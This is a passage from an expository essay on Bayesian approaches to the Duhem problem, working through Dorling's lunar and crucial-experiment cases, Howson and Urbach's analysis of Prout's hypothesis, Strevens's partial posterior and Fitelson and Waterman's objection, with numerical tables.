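In a crucial experiment, which scientists design to decide between a theory and its main rival, r can be 1, as it was in Holt's test of quantum theory. The odds on h are then multiplied by P(¬a), so they fall further when the apparatus is more reliable. An experimenter who gives a probability of 0.99 to her apparatus working properly has to divide the odds on the theory by 100. Where two instruments give conflicting results, as in the 1919 eclipse observations and in Clauser's experiment after Holt's, Dorling again asks which theory better explains the results obtained.

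Dorling did not want his lunar example to encourage people to dismiss refutations. *The Duhem Problem* quotes the end of the 1979 paper, where he says he means to attack the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos, Feyerabend and some of Kuhn's followers. He thought that attitude justified only under "stringent conditions", among them that h is much more probable than 1/2 and that no plausible rival readily explains the result. His later analysis shows that the absence of such a rival keeps the drop in the theory's probability small, while the high prior determines whether the theory is still probable afterwards. An astronomer who began with a probability of 0.3 for Newton's theory would also have lowered it by almost nothing, and would have gone on thinking the theory probably false.

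*The Duhem Problem* argues that the Bayesian method therefore fails when scientists most need it, in a contest between two major theories. This is somewhat overstated, since the formula still gives an answer in such a contest, often a severe one. But the paper is right that the lunar calculation is no guide to such cases, because it depends on there being almost no rival theory that could gain support from the failure.

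Dorling thinks that in the social sciences there is usually a rival theory that predicts the observed result. His main example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism over the long run. (Scholars disagree about whether Marx meant an absolute decline, as Dorling supposes.) Living standards rose. A Marxist could say that workers had gained unexpected power within the system, or that employers had turned out kinder than expected. But Marx could not have predicted the revolution without being nearly certain that nothing of the kind would happen, so the probability of his auxiliary assumptions, P(a), was close to 1. According to Dorling, the probability of rising living standards given the rival theories was also close to 1.

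Suppose a Marxist gives the theory, h, a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.95. If the theory was true, living standards could rise only if the auxiliary was false, so the probability of rising standards given h is at most 0.05. If their probability given ¬h is 1, the odds on h fall from 9 to at most 0.45, a probability of 0.31. If almost all the rivals had also predicted decline, so that r was 1/50, the Marxist could have kept a probability of about 0.87 for the theory.

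A likelihood of nearly 1 on the rivals looks high. Dorling says that in the social sciences it is only too easy to find plausible alternatives that predict the embarrassing result, but anyone who invents a theory after seeing wages rise can make it predict rising wages. Doing so does not raise the likelihood on ¬h, which depends on how probable each rival was before the result. Still, some of Marx's contemporaries could reasonably have expected growing output to make workers better off, and even a likelihood of 0.5 on ¬h would lower the Marxist's probability for h from 0.9 to at most 0.47.

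The contrast is between situations, not fields. Holt's experiment was in physics, yet quantum theory was no better protected from blame there than Marx's theory was. A social scientist's theory would be protected as Newton's was if all its rivals had made the same mistaken forecast.

### Failed predictions that favour the theory

In the lunar case, the odds on h could not have risen, because Dorling gave e the same probability under h and ¬a as under ¬h and ¬a. He thinks the odds on the core hypothesis did rise in the Einstein–de Haas experiment, where the magnetic effect differed from the prediction by a factor of 2.

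Suppose a physicist gives the theory of circulating currents 0.5 and puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that no unknown cause is interfering. She also gives an effect of the observed size a likelihood of 1/10,000 on the rival theories, with or without an unknown cause. If the theory is true and there is an unknown cause, she follows Dorling and gives it a likelihood of about 1. The multiplier for h is then roughly:

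1 / (0.0001 + 0.0001 × 1,000) ≈ 10

Her probability for the theory rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If the effect had been exactly the predicted size, and equally improbable on the rivals, the multiplier would have been about 10,000, so the failed prediction supports the theory much less than a successful one would have. Her probability for the auxiliary falls from 0.999 to 0.09, so she can count the experiment in the theory's favour only if she accepts that an assumption she was almost certain of is probably false.

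Dorling's more ordinary examples don't need anything so mysterious. The auxiliary may simply be that a long calculation contains no mistake. Suppose a theorist has checked her calculation carefully and puts the odds that it is correct at 9, which is not too pessimistic given that Laplace's mistake went uncorrected for more than sixty years. The observed effect is of the kind she predicted but the wrong size. She gives this result a likelihood of 0.1 if the theory is true and she has made a mistake. If the theory is false, she gives it 0.001 whether or not she has made a mistake, because her calculation has no bearing on what the rival theories predict. The multiplier for h is 0.1 / (0.001 + 0.001 × 9) = 10.

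Dorling even describes a case in which a rival's exact success may have favoured the theory that failed. General relativity predicted the observed advance in Mercury's orbit, 42 to 43 seconds of arc a century. Carl Brans and Robert Dicke's competing theory of gravity predicted about 5 seconds less. Dicke argued that astronomers had ignored effects that probably made their figure too high, and that they would probably have to revise it. If the figure was about 5 seconds too high, his theory would lead us to expect a published value of about 43, roughly what astronomers reported, while general relativity would lead us to expect about 48.

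Let h be the Brans–Dicke theory and a the assumption that the astronomers' figure was accurate, and suppose Dicke assigned a probability of only 0.1 to a, or odds of 1/9. If the published figure had a likelihood of 0.3 on h and ¬a and 0.1 on ¬h and ¬a, the multiplier for h would be 0.3 / (0.1 + 1/9), or about 1.4. If the probability of a were 0.5, the multiplier would be about 0.27, and the result would count against h. The argument works only for someone who already distrusts the measurement and so needs good reasons for that distrust. Physicists later abandoned the Brans–Dicke theory because of other evidence, from laser measurements of the distance to the moon. Dorling rightly says that this does not make Dicke's reasoning invalid, but it does not show that his distrust of the figure was justified either.

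### Whether the results survive a change in the numbers

Dorling's figures are guesses, since nobody asked the astronomers of the 1850s for their probabilities. He defends them by saying that the qualitative conclusions are "acceptably robust", meaning that they survive reasonable changes in the inputs. For the moon, he thinks astronomers' probabilities for a ranged from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99. He thinks the choice between 0.6 and 0.9 for h depends largely on how broadly one interprets Newton's theory. No astronomer was committed to the theory holding at every distance and speed.

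For most of this range he is right. With priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, the theory remains more probable than the auxiliary until r reaches 6, which is 300 times his estimate. But at one corner of the range, where the theory's prior is 0.6 and the auxiliary's is 0.99, the theory falls to 0.33 and the auxiliary to 0.44. In terms of odds, which Dorling considers the better measure, the auxiliary still loses far more, falling to less than a hundredth of its earlier odds while the theory falls to about a third. Yet an astronomer with these priors would now think Newton's theory probably false, so the effect on the theory is not negligible, contrary to Dorling's description.

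The 2% estimate for rivals that could explain the acceleration matters most. With the exchanged priors of 0.6 and 0.9, raising it to 20% leaves the theory less probable than the auxiliary, at 0.35 against 0.42. The 2% is better than a bare guess because Dorling supports it with an argument about the kinds of theory that were available. But the estimate also has to cover theories nobody had thought of, and an argument from known theories can't establish what those would have predicted.

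The very low probability for the auxiliary also depends on treating the observation as certain, though much of the evidence came from ancient eclipses. Peter Andreas Hansen used 12.8 seconds rather than the theoretical 6.18 in his tables of the moon because he could not otherwise match the old records and later observations from Greenwich. According to *On the value of the secular acceleration of the mean longitude*, later research found that the theoretical value fitted the eclipses equally well.

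Suppose an astronomer allowed a 1 in 100 chance that the records would misleadingly point to e if Newton's theory was true and there was no disturbance, and the same chance for the rivals that could not explain e. With Dorling's other numbers, the probability of h would still be about 0.90, but the probability of a would be 0.23 instead of 0.003, so the case against the auxiliary would be much weaker.

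It is harder to establish whether any astronomer reasoned this way. *The Duhem Problem* objects that attributing degrees of belief to people long dead takes "heroic assumptions", and offers the simpler explanation that astronomers kept using Newton's theory because they had no other theory of comparable scope. Hartmann (2024), who is sympathetic to Bayesianism as a method, doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed Lakatos. Without a usable alternative, astronomers could have gone on calculating with Newton's theory even after losing much of their confidence in it, so their continued use of it is weak evidence that their confidence stayed near 0.9.

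## Howson and Urbach on Prout's hypothesis and personal probabilities

The astronomers who kept Newton's theory and blamed the tides turned out to be right about the moon. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the same Bayesian method to a case from early nineteenth-century chemistry, in which scientists protected a hypothesis that turned out to be false. *Scientific reasoning* (Howson and Urbach, 2005), first published in 1989, presents the case as part of a Bayesian account of scientific method as a whole.

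### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 William Prout, a medical doctor, proposed in an anonymous paper that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. A year later he suggested that hydrogen might be the basic material of all the elements. The core hypothesis, h, is only the claim about whole multiples.

Chlorine did not quite fit. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints Prout's papers with notes, and his working is easy to follow there. The chemist Thomas Thomson had found chlorine gas to be 2.483 times as dense as air. Prout put the density of hydrogen at 0.0694 on the same scale, which makes chlorine about 35.8 times as heavy. But he got his own figure for chlorine from muriatic acid gas (hydrogen chloride), which contains equal volumes of chlorine and hydrogen. Its measured density was 1.278. Prout raised this to 1.2845, on the grounds that similar experiments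 had given slightly low densities for oxygen and nitrogen. The density of chlorine was then:

2 × 1.2845 − 0.0694 ≈ 2.5

This is 36 times the density of hydrogen, and Prout thought Thomson's 2.483 close enough to agree with it.

Le Moyne College objects that a vague similarity between experiments does not justify altering results that independent investigators had agreed on. Still, Prout had good reason to think the measurements were rough. Thomson measured hydrogen at 0.073, which would make chlorine only 34 times as heavy as hydrogen. Analyses by Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analytical chemist of the time, put the ratio at about 35.3. A chemist who favored whole numbers could reasonably doubt that any of these fractions was exact.

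### The calculation

Howson and Urbach use a measured value of 35.83 for chlorine, which Prout and Thomson changed to 36. Let e be this measurement, and let a be the assumption that the chemists' methods were accurate enough to give the exact weight. According to *The Duhem Problem*, Howson and Urbach thought that chemists like Prout and Thomson were fairly certain of Prout's hypothesis, h, and somewhat more inclined to believe a than to doubt it. They assign priors of 0.9 to h and 0.6 to a, the same as Dorling's for the moon. Given e, the posteriors are 0.878 for h and 0.073 for a.

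Prout already had Thomson's figure for chlorine when he proposed his hypothesis. In such cases Howson and Urbach set the prior by ignoring the evidence, so 0.9 is the confidence a chemist would have had in the hypothesis without knowing that figure.

The priors and posteriors together fix the relative sizes of the likelihoods. Since h and a together rule out e, all the posterior probability falls on the other three combinations: 0.878 on h and ¬a, 0.073 on ¬h and a, and 0.049 on ¬h and ¬a. Dividing each figure by the prior of that combination gives 2.44, 1.22 and 1.22, so the measurement must be twice as probable on h and ¬a as on either combination in which h is false. Likelihoods of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 meet this condition.

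| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of e | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h and ¬a | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| ¬h and a | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| ¬h and ¬a | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0082 | 1 |

The two values of 0.01 make sense for a chemist who thinks that, if Prout is wrong, the measured weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 35 and 36. The chance that it falls within a particular hundredth is then 0.01, whether or not the methods are accurate.

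The 0.02 makes sense if Prout is right and the methods are slightly off, because the measured weight should then tend to fall near a whole number. A chemist would get exactly 0.02 by assuming the error was equally likely to take any value up to a quarter of a unit in either direction. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on 36, the likelihood would be at most about 0.014, however large the typical error, and the posterior of h would be at most 0.84. So 0.02 is a little generous. But spreading the possible weights under ¬h over two units instead of one would halve both values of 0.01, which would more than offset the lower likelihood from the bell curve.

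With these likelihoods, the odds multiplier for h is 2 × P(¬a), or 0.8. The measurement counts against Prout's hypothesis only for someone who thinks the methods are more likely accurate than not. For someone who thinks they are more likely inaccurate, 35.83 slightly supports the hypothesis, because it is closer to a whole number than most fractions are.

Boron's measured weight was harder for Prout's supporters to explain as a small error. On a scale that put hydrogen at 0.125, boron weighed 0.829, but the hypothesis required 0.875. In units of hydrogen, this is 6.63 instead of 7. A measurement like boron's might therefore be no more probable on h and ¬a than on the rivals, or even less probable. The table below shows the effect of this and other changes to the original inputs, made one at a time.

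| Change | Posterior of h | Posterior of a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.073 |
| Likelihood on h and ¬a is 0.01 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
| Likelihood on h and ¬a is 0.005 | 0.643 | 0.214 |
| Likelihood on ¬h and a is 0.1 | 0.529 | 0.441 |
| Prior of h is 0.7 | 0.651 | 0.209 |
| Prior of h is 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Prior of a is 0.95 | 0.474 | 0.500 |

Howson and Urbach themselves report the case with a prior of 0.7 and conclude that their results do not depend much on the initial probabilities. That is true for chemists who begin fairly confident in Prout's hypothesis and only mildly confident in the measurements, but not for the last two rows, where h ends up more likely false than true.

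### Why the rivals matter less than they did for the moon

Howson and Urbach took their method from Dorling, and Mayo describes their figures as very similar to Dorling's but "less striking". The odds on Prout's hypothesis fall by a factor of 1.25, and the odds on the accuracy of the measurements fall by a factor of 19. In Dorling's lunar case, the corresponding factors are 1.03 and 500.

The difference arises because Dorling could argue that hardly any rivals to Newton's theory explained the moon's acceleration, whereas chemists had no comparable argument against a fractional weight for chlorine. The alternative to Prout's hypothesis was that atomic weights could take any value, and 35.83 was as likely as any other. Its likelihood of 0.01 is low mostly because the measurement is precise, and that precision cancels out of the ratio r, which is 1/2 here and 1/50 in Dorling's example.

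Prout's hypothesis therefore needs its high prior to escape most of the blame, which Newton's theory did not. If a chemist gives h a probability of 0.6 and a 0.9, the posterior of h is 0.23 and that of a is 0.69, so she should blame the hypothesis. When the priors were swapped in the same way in the lunar case, most of the blame still fell on the auxiliary.

### Whether the measurements can take the blame and still support the hypothesis

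*The Duhem Problem* objects that the chemists' confidence in h came from measurements made with the same or similar techniques as the measurements that contradicted it. If those techniques were good enough to suggest that atomic weights were whole numbers, the fractional results they produced should have counted against h.

In Bayesian terms, this is an objection to treating h and a as independent. Suppose a chemist would give h a probability of 0.95 if she knew the methods were accurate, but only 0.3 if she knew they were not, since the other elements' nearly whole-number atomic weights would then be little evidence for h. With a at 0.6, her prior for h is 0.69. With the same likelihoods as before, the failed prediction lowers h to 0.44 and a to 0.055. If she had treated the two as independent, with the same priors, h would have fallen only to 0.64. The drop is larger without independence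 because doubting the measurements also removes much of her reason for believing h.

A supporter of Prout could reply that a 1% error changes the weight of chlorine by more than a third of a unit, but changes a weight of 12 by only about an eighth. A chemist might therefore trust the whole numbers for the light elements and still doubt the fraction for chlorine. But that reply depends on good measurements of the light elements, and Prout had few. He assumed a weight for carbon. For phosphorus, he adopted 17.5 on a scale where hydrogen was 1.25, although some of his own experiments gave nearly 20, which is higher by nearly two hydrogen weights.

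Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis* estimates the uncertainty in the density of chlorine at about half the density of hydrogen. With an uncertainty that large, the margin of error for chlorine's density relative to hydrogen's always includes a whole number. The measurements therefore gave equally poor grounds for rejecting Prout's hypothesis and for giving it a probability of 0.9.

### What later chemists found

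Thomson measured more atomic weights and in 1825 reported that they supported Prout. Berzelius replied that it would be kindest to forget that Thomson had published the work. Merz (1906) writes in *The Atomic View of Nature* that the measurements of Berzelius and of Turner in England disproved the hypothesis, that it was forgotten around 1830, and that Dumas revived it in 1840. Jean Servais Stas also began as a believer, but according to Merz he concluded around 1860 that the simple ratios did not exist.

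Under this formula, better methods made the hypothesis harder to keep because P(a) rose as chemists became more confident in their measurements, and the multiplier 2 × P(¬a) shrank. If P(a) were 0.99 and everything else unchanged, a chemist who began at 0.9 for h would end at 0.15. Even so, Charles Marignac answered Stas immediately by blaming another auxiliary, suggesting that mass might not be strictly conserved when the basic material combined to form atoms.

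In the early twentieth century physicists discovered that atoms of the same element can differ in weight. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two such varieties, or isotopes, with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. Chemists could not separate them, so they always measured the average, which is about 35.2 times the weight of hydrogen. Prout's hypothesis was false, and the figure of 35.83 was also too high by about 0.6. This combination, ¬h and ¬a, had a posterior of only 0.049 (bottom row of the table).

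Being wrong does not show that the chemists reasoned badly. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.878 should expect to be wrong about one time in eight. Nobody in 1815 had evidence of isotopes, so the later discovery that each isotope's weight is close to a whole number does not vindicate the chemists either. Whether they reasoned well depends on whether 0.9 was a sensible prior given what they knew. *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical, and argues that Howson and Urbach should have used a much lower prior.

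It also criticizes Howson and Urbach for writing that Prout's hypothesis was still more likely true than false, when the hypothesis was in fact false. This criticism is less fair, because they were describing how confident a chemist should have been at the time, and a person can be justifiably confident of something false.

### Personal probabilities

Howson and Urbach are personalists, so for them there is no simple answer to whether the sceptics or Prout's supporters were right about the prior. They take a probability to be a person's own degree of belief, and there need not be a single correct one for everybody. They describe probabilities as "subjective assessments of credibility, regulated by the requirements that they be overall consistent".

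The consistency requirement is that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. The usual argument for it concerns betting. Suppose a chemist gives Prout's hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and its denial 0.3. He should think £90 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the hypothesis is true, and £30 a fair price for one that pays £100 if it is false. If he buys both, he spends £120 and is certain to get back only £100. *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* notes that critics of this argument doubt that holding a belief commits anyone to such bets. Howson and Urbach treat probabilities as measures of belief, not of betting behaviour.

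Under a further rule, conditionalization, a person who learns e replaces her priors with the posteriors that Bayes' theorem gives. Okasha and Thébault stress in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* that e must be the strongest thing she has learned, so a chemist who has read a weight of 35.83 can't update only on the fact that it was not a whole number.

These rules leave the priors almost entirely open. A Continental chemist who gave h a probability of 0.3, and agreed with Prout's supporters about everything else, would end with h at 0.26 and a at 0.45. A personalist counts both him and the supporter who ends with h at 0.878 as rational. Howson and Urbach compare this with deductive logic, which determines what follows from premises but not which premises to accept. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows how little the calculation settles for anyone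 who disputes the supporters' prior of 0.9. Most objections to personal priors begin with that kind of dispute.

### What Howson and Urbach claim to have solved

Howson and Urbach, as quoted by Mayo, state the Duhem problem as the question of which of the theories behind a failed prediction "should be regarded as the false element". They say that Bayes' theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open and models the kind of reasoning that gave rise to the problem. They conclude that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct", whereas theories of science that do not use probabilities seem to have no way of dealing with the problem.

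The Prout example supports the claim about modelling. It gives a set of beliefs on which it was reasonable to keep the hypothesis and blame the measurements, and it shows which of those beliefs mattered. It answers the question of what *should* be regarded as false only conditionally, because the verdict changes with the chemist's prior. Okasha and Thébault consider it debatable whether such a calculation explains why scientists divide the blame as they do. Even if Prout's supporters had reasoned differently, or had just liked the idea of whole numbers, Howson and Urbach could have chosen the same inputs and reached the same result.

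Howson and Urbach do not claim that people always reason as Bayes' theorem requires. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had concluded from experiments that people do not weigh evidence as Bayesians at all. Howson and Urbach reply that people can make systematic mistakes by a standard they accept. Many people, including some logicians, fail a simple card puzzle that requires only deduction, and nobody concludes that the rules of deduction are wrong. This is a fair defence of Bayes' theorem as a standard for reasoning, but it weakens the argument from history. If a scientist's departure from the theorem is no evidence against the Bayesian model, her agreement with it can't be strong evidence for the model.

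## Strevens's attempt to isolate the effect of the refutation

Dorling, like Howson and Urbach, calculates the full posterior, which is the probability a person should give h after taking account of all the information in the result e. Strevens thinks this is the wrong quantity for dividing blame. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), he points out that e can affect the probability of h in two ways. It refutes the conjunction of h and a, and it may also contain other information that bears on h. The posterior combines both effects, so it does not show how much of the change in h's probability is due to the refutation.

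He makes the point with an invented scientist called Newstein. To put simple numbers on a case of this kind, suppose Newstein has a theory, h, with a prior of 0.9, and an independent auxiliary, a, with a prior of 0.6. A single report, e, contains two findings: the prediction Newstein drew from h and a together failed, and another experiment, which had nothing to do with a, came out as h predicted. The second outcome was ten times as probable if h was true as if it was false. The posterior of h given the whole report is 0.973.

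The refutation counted against h, but the second experiment supported h more strongly, so this result doesn't show that failed predictions are good for Newstein's theory. The second experiment also lowered the probability of a from 0.13 to 0.016, although it didn't test a. This is because the first finding showed that h and a are not both true, and after that anything that supports h counts against a.

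Strevens also charges that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. The charge has some force, because to use Dorling's formula an astronomer needs the probability of the observed acceleration if Newton's theory is true and some unknown disturbance is at work. Neither the theory nor the auxiliary determines that probability. A sceptic could say that an astronomer who chooses a value has already decided where the blame will go.

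### The partial posterior

Strevens's solution is to ask what probability h would have if the result did nothing except refute h and a together. He calls this the partial posterior, Q(h). By definition:

Q(h) = P(h | ¬(ha))

Only one of the three combinations that survive the refutation has h true, namely h¬a. So Q(h) is the prior of that combination divided by the total prior of the three:

Q(h) = P(h¬a) / P(¬(ha))

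The prior of h¬a is P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)], and the prior of ha is P(a|h) × P(h). Substituting these gives Strevens's formula:

Q(h) = P(h)[1 − P(a|h)] / [1 − P(a|h)P(h)]

The formula uses only the prior of h and the probability of the auxiliary given h, with no likelihoods for e. For Newstein it gives 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54) = 0.36/0.46, or 0.783. Swapping the roles of h and the auxiliary gives the auxiliary's partial posterior, which is 0.06/0.46, or 0.130.

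It follows that h always loses probability, unless it was already certain or incompatible with a, because 1 − P(a|h) is otherwise smaller than 1 − P(a|h)P(h). It keeps a larger share of its probability when its prior was higher. It loses more when P(a|h) was higher, so more of the blame falls on the core hypothesis when the auxiliary is well trusted.

| Prior of h | P(a given h) | Q(h) | Q(h) divided by prior | Odds multiplier |
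|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.286 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.53 | 0.1 |

The last column shows that the second property depends on the scale. The refutation has a probability of 1 − P(a|h) if h is true and is certain if h is false, so it multiplies the odds on h by 1 − P(a|h), whatever the prior of h. As with the teacher and the bottle of water, a higher prior leaves h more probable afterwards but does not weaken the evidence against it.

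### Why Strevens rejects independence

Strevens writes P(a|h) instead of P(a) because he doesn't think scientists can usually treat h and a as independent. They have often used the two together, and every earlier test of the pair has made their probabilities depend on each other.

Laplace's apparent success shows how strongly a core hypothesis and an auxiliary can depend on each other. On Dorling's numbers, it raised the probability of Newton's theory to 0.9963 and that of the auxiliary, that disturbances were negligible, to 0.9643. But the two were no longer independent. The auxiliary had a probability of 0.97 if Newton's theory was true but only 0.03 if the theory was false, because the match with the observed figure would then most likely have been a coincidence involving some disturbance.

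Suppose a later observation had refuted the pair and done nothing else. With P(a|h) at 0.97, Strevens's formula gives the theory a probability of 0.897, and the corresponding formula for the auxiliary gives 0.003. These match Dorling's figures for the failed prediction, because the refutation leaves the same three rows of his table. An astronomer who used 0.9963 for the theory and 0.9643 for the auxiliary as if the two were independent would get 0.906 for the theory, which is nearly right, but 0.09 for the auxiliary, which is about thirty times too high.

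This would not have troubled Dorling much. He says that independence is not very crucial to his analysis and that he assumes it mainly to state his results simply. He also prefers to read the auxiliary narrowly. If a is only the claim that this thermometer is working this afternoon, yesterday's tests with other thermometers will have created little dependence between a and h. This narrow reading suits equipment that scientists can check or replace better than it suits an assumption such as the absence of tidal friction, which astronomers relied on in many calculations at once. Both methods can handle dependence, so it is not the main disagreement between them.

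### The two accounts on the same numbers

Under Dorling's and Strevens's accounts, the blame can fall on different hypotheses even when the priors are the same. Writers who apply the Bayesian approach sometimes treat the two accounts as one. Gershman (2019), for example, cites both as contributors to a single framework, which he uses to discuss the resistance to contrary evidence that psychologists often class as a flaw in reasoning.

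| Priors for the moon | Hypothesis | Strevens's Q | Dorling's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| h 0.9, a 0.6 | h | 0.783 | 0.897 |
| | a | 0.130 | 0.003 |
| h 0.6, a 0.9 | h | 0.130 | 0.560 |
| | a | 0.783 | 0.067 |

With Dorling's original priors, the blame falls on the auxiliary under both accounts, though Q lowers the probability of Newton's theory much more than Dorling's account does and leaves the auxiliary a real chance of being true. With the priors swapped, the blame falls on Newton's theory under Q but still on the auxiliary under Dorling's account.

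The difference is easiest to see in the odds. Since e has a likelihood of 0 on ha, the full multiplier for h splits exactly into two factors:

Odds multiplier for h = [1 − P(a|h)] × [P(e|h¬a) / P(e|¬h)]

The first factor is the effect of the refutation, the multiplier that gives Q. The second factor is the rest of e's effect on the probability of h. It compares how well h, without its auxiliary, explains the result to how well the rivals explain it. This factorization does not require h and a to be independent.

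| Case | Refutation alone | Everything else | Full multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's thermometer | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Holt's test of quantum theory | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prout and chlorine | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Moon, original priors | 0.4 | 2.43 | 0.97 |
| Moon, priors exchanged | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Einstein–de Haas | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |

Dorling reported that the failed prediction had a negligible effect on Newton's theory, but the table suggests that the refutation itself cut the odds on the theory by more than half. The theory regained nearly all of this loss because its rivals could not explain the observed acceleration. In the Einstein–de Haas experiment, the refutation alone would have lowered the probability of the theory of circulating currents from 0.5 to 0.001. The probability ended at 0.91 only because an effect of roughly the predicted kind was so improbable on any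 other theory.

An astronomer who knew that the prediction about the moon had failed, but not the observed value, would come close to Q in practice. She would give Newton's theory a probability of about 0.78 and the auxiliary about 0.14.

### Whether the rivals' performance belongs in the answer

A scientist who knows the observed value should use all her evidence, and nobody in this debate thinks she should believe h to degree Q(h). The dispute is over which number is the right answer to Duhem's question.

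The Newstein case supports Strevens up to a point. A successful experiment that happens to be in the same report is irrelevant to why the prediction failed, so an account of blame should leave it out. But Q also leaves out how well each surviving combination explains the result, which is highly relevant. A detective who knows that the cook and the gardener can't both be telling the truth should also consider the thief's size 12 footprint when deciding which of them lied.

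The scientist can also exclude the irrelevant finding without using Q. She can split the report in two and calculate the effect of the failed prediction, including the observed value, before she considers the second experiment. Dorling's method then gives the effect of the failure on Newstein's theory, unaffected by the later success. So the example shows that one must be careful about what goes into e, but not that blame should depend on the bare refutation.

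Strevens's separation is still useful. Astronomers who say that the failed prediction hardly affected Newton's theory may have forgotten that this depended on the rivals explaining e badly. Separating the two factors reveals this dependence and shows what someone who disagrees should examine. Someone who doesn't know how well the rivals explain e can also still calculate Q, though not the posterior. Strevens bases his account of ad hoc rescues on Q as well. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two models directly and concludes that Dorling's is the better solution.

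### When everything else cancels out

Strevens has a further reason for thinking that Q matters. In many cases, he argues, the refutation is the only thing about e that makes much difference to h, so that Q is close to the full posterior. For the two to be exactly equal, e must be as probable on h¬a as on the three surviving combinations taken together:

P(e|h¬a) = P(e|¬(ha))

The right-hand side is an average of P(e|h¬a) and P(e|¬h), so this means that the second factor in the odds multiplier is 1.

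Dorling's crucial experiments meet the condition. His formulas for them multiply the odds on h by P(¬a) and the odds on a by P(¬h). If h and a are independent, 1 − P(a|h) equals P(¬a), so Strevens's formula gives the same results. With priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, both give 0.783 and 0.130. Strevens's general answer is therefore the same as Dorling's answer for crucial experiments, and the practical disagreement is about how often other failed predictions resemble crucial experiments.

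Strevens thinks they often do when a concerns the experimental conditions, such as whether the apparatus was working. This is plausible at first sight. If the apparatus has broken down, its readings may not depend on whether h is true, so the experimenter should expect the same readings either way. Dorling accepts much the same about unknown disturbances.

Holt's experiment fits the argument if one simplifies the experiment as Dorling does. Holt found weaker correlations than quantum theory predicts. Dorling treats such a result as certain if quantum theory was false or the apparatus was too insensitive, so it has a likelihood of 1 on every combination of hypothesis and auxiliary except the one it refutes.

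Another of Dorling's examples comes close to this. Sigmund Freud inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that the patient had, as a small child, seen his parents having sex in a particular position. The parents denied it. A defender of Freud can say that they had repressed the memory. The parents would deny it if it had never happened, whether or not their memories were good, and also if it had happened and they had repressed it. So the denial has a likelihood close to 1 on all three surviving combinations. If the defender starts with independent probabilities of 0.7 for Freud's inference and 0.8 for the reliability of the parents' word, he should end with about 0.32 for the inference and 0.55 for the parents, as Q requires.

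The general argument has a gap, though. If a broken apparatus gives the same readings whether or not h is true, then P(e|h¬a) equals P(e|¬h¬a). The argument says nothing about P(e|¬ha), the probability of the result if the apparatus works and one of the rivals is true. That probability depends on the rivals. Writing r, as before, for P(e|¬ha) divided by P(e|h¬a), and assuming independence, the second factor becomes:

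1 / [P(¬a) + r × P(a)]

This equals 1 only if r is 1. If the apparatus is unreliable, r doesn't matter much. With P(a) at 0.2, the factor cannot exceed 1.25, even if the rivals rule out the result. With P(a) at 0.9 it can be as large as 10, and with P(a) at 0.99 as large as 100. So Strevens's argument works best for equipment nobody trusts much. But scientists tend to rely on equipment they trust, and then they still have to ask how well the rivals explain the result.

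The student's thermometer is an example. Her auxiliary concerns only her apparatus, and she thinks an inaccurate thermometer is equally likely to read 103 in any of the liquids the bottle might hold. Yet Q gives her hypothesis about the water a probability of 0.286, while the correct posterior is only 0.174, because an accurate thermometer could well read 103 in salt water. If she had been almost sure that a mislabelled bottle would hold tap water, with r at 0.02, the correct posterior would have been 0.772, but Q would still have been 0.286.

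Even the first half of the argument can fail, because faulty equipment is often only slightly off and its readings still carry information. This is why the measured weight of chlorine, 35.83, was twice as probable if Prout's hypothesis was true and the methods were inaccurate as it was if the hypothesis was false. So the second factor was 2, even though the chemist's auxiliary was about experimental accuracy.

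How much the person knows about the result is a better guide to whether Q is close to the posterior than the subject matter of a. If she knows only that the prediction failed, and the failure was nearly certain on every surviving combination, Q will be close to the posterior. The more precisely she knows what happened instead, the more likely it is that the rivals predict it better or worse than h does.

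### Fitelson and Waterman's objection

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005) argued in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* that this condition is a much stronger simplification than it looks. They supported this with a theorem about using Q to compare h with a.

The partial posteriors of h and a have the same denominator, so subtracting one from the other gives:

Q(h) − Q(a) = [P(h) − P(a)] / [1 − P(ha)]

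The denominator is positive, so whichever hypothesis was more probable before the refutation is more probable afterwards. It also loses less, because the odds on h are multiplied by 1 − P(ha)/P(h) and the odds on a by 1 − P(ha)/P(a), and the multiplier is larger for the hypothesis with the higher prior. A scientist who uses Q can therefore tell which hypothesis will take more of the blame from which one she believed more firmly at the start, without knowing what the experiment was or how it came out.

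*The Duhem Problem* remarks that people might expect a failed prediction to lower the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary by a similar amount, or at least a similar proportion. With Q, that happens only if the two probabilities were equal to begin with.

Fitelson and Waterman thought this made Duhem's problem too easy. An 11-ticket lottery shows that Q can differ from the posterior even when h and a start out equally probable.

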